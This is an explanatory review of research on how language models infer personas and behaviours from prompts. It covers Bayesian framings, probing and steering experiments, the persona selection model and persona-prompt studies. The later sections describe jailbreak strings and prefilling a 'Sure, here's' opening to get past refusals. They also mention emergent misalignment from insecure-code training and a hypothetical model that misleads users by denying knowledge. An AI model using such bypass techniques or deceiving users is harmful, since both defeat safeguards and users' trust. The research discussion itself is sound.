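# How language models infer personas and behaviours from prompts: the evidence and its limits

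## What a prompt does, and what it means to infer a persona from it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. That earlier text, including any previous turns of a conversation, is called the prompt. A prompt often indicates who is supposed to be speaking, or to whom. A social scientist piloting a survey may tell a model to answer as a retired teacher. A company may open every conversation with a paragraph describing a patient, friendly helper, and a user may unintentionally reveal their age or home region. The model's answers tend to change in all these cases. A common explanation is that the model infers from the prompt what kind of person is involved and writes accordingly. Experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test whether this explanation is right and how far it goes.

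### How a prompt turns into text

Given a string of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay or a reply. The model is therefore a conditional distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far), and the prompt supplies the first of those tokens. A prompt can affect the output only by changing the probabilities of what comes next.

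A base model is trained only to predict the next token, over an enormous body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may continue an instruction instead of following it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of a list of exercises. Developers therefore add post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. It uses instructions paired with good responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and problems whose answers a computer can check. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that the model uses to make predictions.

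A prompt does not change a model's weights. Examples in a prompt can still change how the model behaves, which is called in-context learning, but the change lasts only while the examples remain in the model's context. Commercial systems begin each conversation with a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave. The one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.

Even a base model can pass for an assistant with the right prompt. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a prompt made up of a preamble that introduces the character, some sample dialogue in which the character speaks, and then the user's words. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention an early version with fourteen sample conversations, and argue that post-training refines this sort of character rather than replacing it with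 something different. The result is the assistant persona, the helpful AI character that a post-trained model plays by default. Any other character that a prompt calls for has to displace this persona, at least in part.

Here, a persona means a pattern of behaviour that fits a short description of a character across different tasks, which an experiment can test. For example, wariness about loans, ladders and second-hand cars begins to look like a persona, but one wary answer about a loan is not enough. A persona prompt is the text that tells a model what kind of person or character to answer as. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the persona from the prompt. This distinction matters because the pattern may fail to appear when a prompt requests it, or may appear when no prompt does.

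### Three kinds of evidence about a persona

The plainest way to convey a character is to describe it, as in "You are a cautious accountant." Such descriptions vary. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the prompts of 47 papers that simulate social groups. Some prompts tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", others tell it to think of a Hispanic woman, and others stage a short interview in which the character states her gender and ethnicity. The identity may be given as an ordinary phrase, as form-like entries, or only through a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

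A prompt can also supply clues, or demonstrations, without mentioning accountants or caution. It might contain three earlier answers: "I keep six months' expenses in savings. I read the whole lease before signing. I would want to see the receipts." Caution is then a latent variable, something that shapes a text without being stated in it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) built prompts of this type from up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each question came with the answer that a certain character, such as a psychopath, would give. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses lists of first-person statements as accumulating evidence about an unnamed character.

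Other cues are incidental, such as a first name or a turn of dialect in a message written for another purpose ("Hiya, Maureen in accounts here, can you check this formula?"). In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested such cues by prefacing a medical question with a note that the user's name is Tyrone, or by rewriting the question in African American English.

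Incidental cues usually concern the user, whereas descriptions and demonstrations usually concern the character whose words the model is producing. A model could estimate what its reader is like and adapt, or estimate what the writer is like and imitate them, and an experiment on one does not show whether the model does the other. These categories can overlap. The name "Ms. Garcia", for example, is a cue that also serves as a description, though a weaker one than an explicit label. According to earlier research reviewed in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), explicit labels can bring a model closer to a group's views than names do.

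### The claim, taken apart

The claim that a model infers a persona from a prompt has three parts: the model estimates some property that the prompt does not state, this estimate changes the text the model generates, and the change extends to matters the prompt never mentioned.

A model may estimate a persona without choosing a single one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on one object, and each answer had only narrowed the range of candidates. Shanahan and colleagues propose that characters work the same way, but take no position on whether the network represents the candidates explicitly.

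Bigelow and colleagues put this into a formula. Let x be the prompt, y the model's output and c a possible persona. Then, summing over all the personas,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x).

The last factor is the estimated probability of each persona given the prompt, and the factor before it describes how someone of that kind would write. As a made-up example, suppose the odds that a writer is cautious start at 1 to 99, and each of the careful answers above is three times as likely to come from a cautious person as from anyone else. If the answers count as independent clues, four of them multiply the odds by 81, which makes the probability 45%. A fifth raises it to 71%. Researchers usually work with log odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition and each of these answers adds the same amount.

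The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that predicting text well requires estimates of roughly this kind. But a formula can fit a model's answers even if the network doesn't calculate p(c | x) anywhere. To investigate whether it does, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to identify a property from those numbers, such as whether the prompt came from a cautious person. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, often the average for cautious texts minus the average for reckless ones, and check whether the model's writing changes.

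Probing and steering test different things, and the accountant example shows why both are necessary. A probe might distinguish the accountant's prompts from a gambler's almost perfectly while the model gives both of them the same mortgage advice. In that case, the estimate exists but has no effect on the advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, warns that a network can hold information that none of its later steps use, and that a probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property, such as how common the words are. Steering along the probe's direction is a better test, since a consistent change in the advice is evidence that the direction matters. Finding no change after deleting the direction is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information in more than one place.

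Now suppose the estimate does affect the text, but only on questions about money. After the three careful answers, the model recommends a fixed-rate mortgage and a second opinion. When asked whether a fifty-year-old should take up motorcycling, however, it replies as it would have without the prompt. This shows a style of financial advice, but it isn't enough evidence of a persona. A persona should also affect the answer about motorcycling, which is unrelated to accounts or leases.

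Even a model that met every criterion might describe accountants inaccurately. It could portray them as timid about everything, from motorcycles to foreign food, when real accountants are not. Human fidelity is how closely a persona's answers match those of the people it represents. Measuring it requires separate evidence, from surveys of actual people.

### What else could explain the change

An experimenter who adds "You are a cautious accountant" to a prompt and gets more careful answers has learned little about whether the model inferred a persona, because plain instruction following would produce the same result. Post-training rewards models for doing as they are told, and the sentence also works as an instruction to write carefully. Marks and colleagues make a related point about training data. Insecure code is a sign of a malicious or careless author if nobody requested it, but only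 of compliance if someone did. Behaviour that a prompt requests is likewise poor evidence about character, so the evidence has to come from behaviour the instruction did not cover.

Lutz and colleagues used prompts written entirely in English to have models write self-descriptions and social media biographies for characters from different racial and ethnic groups. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic characters were mainly in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. No one had instructed the models to switch languages, so obedience doesn't explain the result. It isn't clear evidence of inference either, because the word "Hispanic" often appears near Spanish text online, and that association alone might be enough to cause the switch. Prompts that contain only clues avoid the problem of obedience more fully, because they include no instruction to adopt a persona.

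When a prompt includes sample answers, the model may be copying them rather than inferring a persona. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open-source models in many cases match the style of a dialogue more closely than human speakers do. If the accountant's sample answers are short and full of hedges, a model that reproduces the hedges will look cautious on any measure that counts them. Bigelow and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of copying. In each of their sets of persona questions, "Yes" is the in-character answer to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model gains nothing by repeating a favourite answer. Demonstrations may also teach less than they seem to. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, apparently because examples mostly convey the task and the format.

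The most troublesome alternative explanation is that a model may react to almost any change of wording. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points apart. That model is now old, but persona prompts have the same weakness in newer ones. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that details irrelevant to a task, such as a name or a colour, frequently made performance worse, even in the largest models it tested. If "an accountant named Colin" gets different answers from "an accountant", then some of the effect of "a cautious accountant" may come from adding a word. However, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) cites 2025 research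 which found that rigid methods of extracting an answer from a model's output can exaggerate this sensitivity.

Researchers usually try to isolate a persona's effect by changing one thing at a time. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts that ask the same question and differ in a single attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk. It defines the persona effect as the resulting change in the log odds of the answer. If a model prompted as a cautious accountant turns down a loan with probability 0.8, and one prompted as a bold accountant does so with probability 0.6, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the persona effect is 0.98. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, but not the difference between the words "cautious" and "bold" themselves, so Lutz and colleagues also wrote two alternative phrasings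 of every template.

Incidental cues are harder to study this way because they rarely vary one at a time. Rewriting a question in dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary along with what it suggests about the speaker. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the model OLMo-2 to guess users' race, dialect never led it to answer "Black", yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its advice than in the advice of the two other models they tested. They conclude that linguistic form can change answers with no measurable inference, though they acknowledge that a model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to what it represents internally. Past conversations differ in even more ways. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed real conversations before requests for advice and looked for what best predicted the replies. Whether the earlier conversation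 was about job hunting or travel predicted recommended salaries better than the user's age or gender did.

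## The argument that predicting text requires inferring who wrote it

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can capture something about writers' beliefs and goals, even though its training text contains no direct evidence of what they were thinking. Beliefs and goals affect which words a writer uses next, so inferring them helps the model predict the text. Critics often cite the lack of direct evidence as a reason to doubt that a model can do this.

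### The premises

Andreas starts from the fact that people write for reasons, and borrows a model of action that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. A person's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be produce an intention, and the intention produces an action. Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe and wants the neighbours to stay alive forms an intention to warn them, then writes "Don't use the bridge." With B for beliefs, D for desires, I for the intention and U for the text, the process is

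(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I),

where the sign ~ marks a random draw from a distribution. Training data contains only the U's, from millions of people.

Texts on the web contradict one another on almost everything, but most single documents are coherent because one person wrote each of them in one state of mind. The start of a document therefore helps predict the rest of it in a way that an average over the web could not. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, but a plausible continuation depends on what else a person who did would believe.

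Models of the time often failed at this. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a 2022 version of GPT-3 added that she always made it for the narrator in childhood. The addition is grammatical but contradicts the first sentence, so an author with a consistent memory of their childhood would not write it.

The argument shows that inferring the author helps prediction, which is weaker than showing that prediction requires it. How much it helps depends on how strongly the hidden trait affects the words. Whether an author is writing in French affects every word, while an author's caution about ladders affects very few, so training puts much less pressure on a network to represent the caution. A network may also get most of the benefit by learning simpler patterns. For example, the word "energy" becomes more likely once an article has used the word "chakra", and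 a network can learn that without representing anyone who believes in chakras.

Andreas makes two limited claims about actual models. The first (C1) is that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and of other people mentioned in it. The second (C2) is that these representations help cause the model's output, much as a person's state of mind helps cause what they write. Neither claim covers the further idea that this effect extends to matters the prompt never mentioned.

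### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

To illustrate the argument, Andreas invented an encyclopedia about a small world described by statements such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. An article lists ten statements that its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM to predict them. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called a hidden state.

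Inferring the author's type makes the next statement easier to predict. Suppose the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and authors choose statements at random. An O-type author has a 1 in 32 chance of drawing five statements in a row from A's set, while an A-type author always draws from that set. After five such statements, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is A-type rather than O-type, and the next statement has a 98.5% probability of coming from A's set. A network that ignored the earlier statements could do no better than 50%. If it wrote articles, all ten statements would come from a single set in only about one article in 500.

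The trained network did far better than that. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the true share of one third each. Andreas also trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token, and it identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy. If each statement is one token, that is about the best score possible under the assumptions above, because one in 16 O-type articles will by chance keep to a single set in their first five tokens.

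These results support C1. To test C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to the average for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time, although it had not been trained to be steered this way.

The demonstration is clean partly because this world contains little else to learn. Its authors have no traits apart from their beliefs, and every belief of an A-type author appears many times in the training articles. The network therefore never had to infer what an A-type author would think about something new, as it would have to do to model a persona.

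### Reviewers, beakers and Professor Smith

For evidence from real text, Andreas drew on earlier experiments with models that are now very old. Product reviews resemble the encyclopedia in that reviewers contradict each other, but a single reviewer usually either likes the product or doesn't. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When Radford and colleagues fixed that unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, though some of the negative ones still contained a positive sentence.

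Both claims hold for sentiment, but sentiment is very different from character. The unit's value also changed within a review, so it may have tracked the text's tone rather than estimated the reviewer's opinion. Andreas also cites a 2021 experiment on beliefs. Researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the representation affected the output, but it concerns the state of a beaker rather than anyone's character.

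The case closest to a persona prompt involves TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite popular but false answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried several prompts on the largest version of GPT-3. The default prompt contained ordinary trivia questions with their answers. A "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully and aimed to tell the truth, and a "harmful" one contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of these prompts revealed the facts being tested. On Andreas's reading, the model could already distinguish the true answers from the popular ones, and the prompt indicated which kind of author to imitate.

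Andreas reports that roughly 38% of answers were true with the default prompt, 58% with Professor Smith and under 20% with the harmful prompt. Lin and colleagues' full results give a much lower figure for the default prompt, 20.4%, which makes the professor's effect look even larger. However, they count "No comment" as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
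|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Professor Smith (helpful) | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theories (harmful) | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

About nine-tenths of the gain from the Professor Smith prompt came from answers that gave no useful information. A professor might well decline to answer a loaded question, but the prompt also stated the aim of being truthful, so the model may have just followed that instruction. The harmful prompt is better evidence, because it reduced the share of answers that were both true and informative by two-fifths on questions unrelated to its examples. But a model that only continued the tone of those examples might have done the same.

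### Why truthfulness might be a single trait

A doctor may be reliable on vaccines but not on copyright, so it isn't obvious why a model should learn truthfulness as one general trait. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful sources resemble one another in other ways, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call a group of similar authors a "persona". Their persona hypothesis is that a model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its activations and writes accordingly. They add that this works only if the truthful authors in the training data have features in common, which an experiment can check.

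Joshi and colleagues first tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They trained a probe on Alpaca's activations as it processed a TruthfulQA question, to predict whether its answer would be true before it wrote anything. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, slightly better than chance. Since the probe used only the question, the researchers think it probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it. If so, the result may show only that leading questions mislead the model, not that the model infers an author.

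Fine-tuning on true answers raised Alpaca's truthfulness on unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false ones lowered it to 10%. Extra training on ordinary trivia did not help. Putting twenty true examples in the prompt also raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not. The benefit was much less clear outside TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

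To test the condition about training data, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial arithmetic dataset. Each training example names an agent and gives an equation, and every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always use the true meanings and others nearly always use the false ones. In another, each agent is truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, so there is no group of generally truthful agents.

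They then introduced new agents whose behaviour the network had seen on three operators, and tested it on a fourth. When the training data included a truthful group, the network gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful on the other three operators and false answers for one who had been untruthful. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in its training data was untruthful about the fourth operator. The network had predicted an agent's behaviour on an operator for which it had no record of that agent, which the encyclopedia did not test. Its success depended on which traits occurred together in the training data.

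The same experiment hints at a mechanism. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever kind of agent the equation named, and much more accurately than the answer to an unrelated calculation. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that suits the agent. However, each equation in the data names the agent that produced it, while a reader of ordinary text has to infer who wrote it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they accept that the features connecting truthful authors in real text could be superficial.

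### When "chicken" means careful reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) made the same kind of change to the training data of a working language model and studied how the first words of a response affect the rest. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. When they made its response begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78%. "Okay" contains no mathematics, but it opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the data from a late stage of the model's training.

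Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training on a smaller scale. Without the edit, the model solved 2.4% of the problems when its response began with "Chicken", and in one case it invented a question about chicken nuggets. With the edit, it solved 37.2%, nearly the same as with "Okay". It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food elsewhere. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". When told to "Think duck duck goose", the model solved 6% of the problems without this edit and 17% with it. The same edited model solved 15% when told to "Think step by step".

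They also compared the model's activations with its activations on training documents. After "Okay", the activations moved towards those for the reasoning examples, and 97% of the responses included phrases about checking the work. After "To", they moved towards those for textbook-style explanations, and only 5% of the responses included such phrases. After "Answer", they moved towards those for short question-and-answer documents.

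This fits Andreas's argument quite well. In the edited data, long, careful solutions began with "chicken", so a good predictor should treat the word as a sign that one is coming. But the model appears to infer a kind of document, and the experiment doesn't require it to represent a person with beliefs and desires. The sign can also be arbitrary, so "You are a cautious accountant" may work partly because of the texts in which similar sentences appeared during training, and not only because of what it means. It is unclear how common such cues are. Wang and colleagues found none that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspect that the effect is especially strong in models trained on many machine-written solutions with the same opening.

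### From authors to the assistant

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which Andreas's argument does not directly address. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the argument to these models. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example works as evidence about that character, so training on a reply to a question should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code produces hostile replies on unrelated subjects.

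The strictest version of the account treats fine-tuning as the same operation as prompting, because both supply evidence that the model uses to keep predicting text. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong, partly because of an experiment with coin flips. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant answering a probability question about dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model was typically close to 50% for each. Someone reporting a coin flip has no reason to favour heads, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user.

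Much of the evidence for this account concerns continuity between base models and assistants. For example, an "Assistant Axis" found in the activations of post-trained models also exists in their base versions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, and presents this as direct support for the account. The support is mild, because almost any theory in which models learn about emotion from human writing would predict the same result.

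*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which models were trained on stories whose characters react in opposing ways to the same trigger, such as being forbidden to recommend something. The assistant picked up the behaviour of whichever character was more like an assistant. This happened even in the first turn of a conversation, though less often than in longer conversations. The finding also held for other characters set up by a system prompt, and for characters that base models played after seeing examples. Resemblance between characters therefore affected what the models learned, as expected under the persona selection model.

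The idea of selection may understate how much the assistant differs from other roles. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *role playing vs self modelling*, compares the assistant role with that of John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy soon encounters evidence that it is not Kennedy. The assistant, however, is supposed to have users, a Python interpreter and memory files, and the model usually does have them. The default persona may therefore be stable partly because it fits the model's circumstances.

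### Mistakes that no character would make

Some language model behaviour doesn't look like that of any persona. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5 has also contradicted itself in a way that people seldom do about a sum they have just checked. When Marks and colleagues asked it whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, called it incorrect in its reply, then apologised and called it true at the end of the same reply.

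Marks and colleagues answer with an analogy about a novel in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Both explanations are consistent with the author still writing a character. The number could also be part of a coded message to readers that has nothing to do with the character, which would suggest that the author had stopped writing one. Marks and colleagues think most of the model's strange mistakes fit the first two explanations, and describe the model as trying but failing to simulate the assistant.

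This explanation makes the theory untestable unless someone measures what the model can do independently of the persona. Otherwise, human-like behaviour counts in favour of the theory, and any other behaviour counts as a failed attempt to be human-like. For example, if a model can't count the letters in "strawberry" under any prompt, its failure as an assistant isn't evidence about personas. But if it counts them correctly when asked to play a spelling-bee judge, lack of ability doesn't explain its failure as an assistant.

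Inability to add can't explain the 3 + 5 case, because the model had the right answer moments earlier. Marks and colleagues guess that the model represents the assistant in two incompatible ways: as someone who replies "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and as someone knowledgeable. They came up with this guess after seeing the result, but it can be tested. If it is right, a prompt that asks for a primary-school teacher marking homework should weaken the bias towards "No", whereas a quirk in how the network handles such questions should persist whoever is speaking. They don't describe such a test.

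Marks and colleagues' explanation of jailbreak strings is only partly testable. These strings are near-gibberish, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare using them to getting a story's author drunk. The search looks for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and they argue that the rest follows because a character who has agreed to help usually does so. This second step is easy to check and holds up, since writing such an opening for the model is a common way to get past its refusals. Calling the first step, in which the string produces the opening, a bug doesn't explain why those particular strings work.

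Explaining known results is also easier than predicting new ones. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, a defender of the theory could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers. Results that came after the theory, such as those in *Story Imprinting*, are therefore more useful.

Even consistently human-like text would not prove that a persona is in control. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train the network to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still misleads its users. Asking about the 2022 World Cup might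 reveal which it learned, because Bob should know nothing about that event either, while a dishonest Alice would have no reason to hide what she knows.

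## How generated text changes when the prompt describes a persona

Adding a description such as "You are a dentist" to a prompt usually changes a model's answers. A change of wording alone can also do that, so an experimenter needs to know how much the answers change when the added sentence describes nobody in particular.

### Separating the persona from the extra words

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, controlled for the effect of wording. They started prompts with "You are a" and one of 162 personas, including occupations, religions, sexualities, ideologies and political figures. For the control, they replaced the persona with "helpful assistant" or one of 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. All 30 phrases mean roughly the same thing, so differences in the models' answers to them should come from the wording. Another condition had no persona.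 Seven models, from the small Gemma-2b to GPT-4, answered questions from five datasets on general knowledge, popular misconceptions, social stereotypes, personal attitudes and the offensiveness of tweets.

In every model and dataset, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. The paraphrases' results mostly stayed close to those with no persona. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over the three datasets whose questions have correct answers, the best and worst personas were 20.77 points apart for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 points apart for GPT-4.

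The control probably underestimates the effect of wording. Its 30 paraphrases of one phrase are more alike than personas such as "dentist" and "Fidel Castro", and the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 162 items than among 30. The patterns that recurred across models are better evidence, since a quirk in how one model handles one word would not produce them. "Person of atheism belief" was among the ten most accurate personas on TruthfulQA in all seven models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education. Personas with fascist, populist or nationalist ideologies consistently scored lower than liberal and democratic ones on both tests. The descriptions included nothing about the questions, so the models had connected each label with a way of answering, whether by inferring a character or by simple association.

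Models refused requests inconsistently across personas. GPT-4 refused 97.85% of the attitude questions when told to answer as Jörg Haider, an Austrian far-right politician, and 22.82% when told to answer as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg. The reason given in its refusals, that it could not respond as a real person, applied equally to both. Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of requests when the persona was "black person" and 3.00% when it was "african-american person".

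### Style and stated traits

Style is the easiest thing for a persona description to change. In *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting*, Gu, Degachi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play eight charity fundraisers, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and inclined to argue from emotion or from logic. They counted words in 19 categories, such as words expressing certainty or anxiety. Twelve categories differed significantly between personalities in GPT-4's text, but only four in GPT-3.5's. Both models are now outdated, and because the prompt explicitly asked for these traits, the experiment mainly tested whether the models followed instructions.

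Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, prompted models to show personality traits to different degrees. They used the Big Five, a standard set of traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They combined 104 adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to request each trait at nine levels. The models then rated 300 questionnaire statements one at a time, so no answer could influence a later one. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Scores from Google's Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels.

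A model told that it is extremely talkative needs very little inference to agree that it is talkative. The more informative result is that traits the prompt left out mostly stayed the same, so the models were not simply giving extreme answers to everything. Setting all five traits at once was harder. The agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 8B, a much smaller model, ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

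Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts and used a separate program to rate the personality expressed in them. The requested levels and the ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 on average, depending on the model. The traits carried over to a different task, although the prompt still described them. The models may also have exaggerated the traits, since their questionnaire scores correlated with the personality in their posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. A model given only a list of adjectives and a short biography has little else to write about, whereas people also post about everyday things such as their jobs and dinners. Posts written at the highest level of neuroticism were full of words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous".

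Newer models may still adopt a role's manner more readily than its outlook. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks for which real users had assigned a role. The models scored higher for using the role's tone and vocabulary than for reflecting its perspective and experience, but human raters often disagreed about the tone, so the comparison is rough.

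### Opinions and values

To study opinions, Luz de Araujo and Roth gave their personas questionnaires on seven attitudes, including altruism, empathy and traditionalism. They averaged each answer over 31 wordings of the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fascist persona scored 1.93 for altruism, while the next-lowest ideology, conservatism, scored 3.44. "Man" scored higher for traditionalism than the other gender personas in every model. Scores for racist beliefs, however, rarely went above 3, even for characters who should hold such beliefs. GPT-3.5 was an exception, scoring 4.61 as Benito Mussolini.

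Models given the same personas also rated how offensive and racist a set of tweets was. GPT-3.5 gave much lower ratings as a comedian than as any other persona, although "You are a comedian" contains no instruction about tweets. In most models, personas whose questionnaire answers treated hate speech as harmful also tended to give tweets targeting black people higher ratings for offensiveness. Human raters show the same correlation. The persona descriptions mentioned neither task, and a persona should produce this kind of consistency between them.

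Human participants who endorsed racist beliefs rated tweets targeting black people as less offensive than other participants did, but rated tweets written in African American English as more offensive. Most models' personas did not distinguish between the two kinds of tweet in this way. They seem to have varied in general sensitivity to offence rather than in prejudice against a particular group.

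A persona's opinions can also affect answers to factual questions. One of the datasets describes two people from different social groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. When the description doesn't give enough information to tell, the correct answer is "unknown", but personas chose the person from their own group more often than other personas did. Because many of these answers contradicted a stereotype, 12 of the 18 personas tested this way had the lowest bias of all personas against their own group. All 18 ranked lower for accuracy on questions about their own group than overall.

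### Whether an expert persona knows more

People often tell a model that it is an expert in the hope of getting better answers. Salewski and colleagues helped to popularise the idea in 2023 with experiments in which models took on different ages and kinds of expertise. But *Principled Personas* points out that those experiments did not test the models without a persona. Without that comparison, if a model does better at physics as a physicist than as a historian, the physicist persona could have improved its answers or the historian persona could have made them worse.

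Tests of prompts that describe a persona have found little benefit. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles in 2024 and found no reliable improvement. A Wharton report from late 2025 by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues concludes in its subtitle that "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy".

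Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest that a persona may help slightly with questions in its own field, though not in every field. Averaged over their models, "psychologist" was the most accurate persona on MMLU's psychology questions, but it ranked 56th on MMLU as a whole, where using no persona ranked first. Health personas did badly even on health questions, with an average rank of 58.6, and using no persona again ranked first. However, the health personas included veterinarians and orthodontists, whose expertise would not help with most of the questions.

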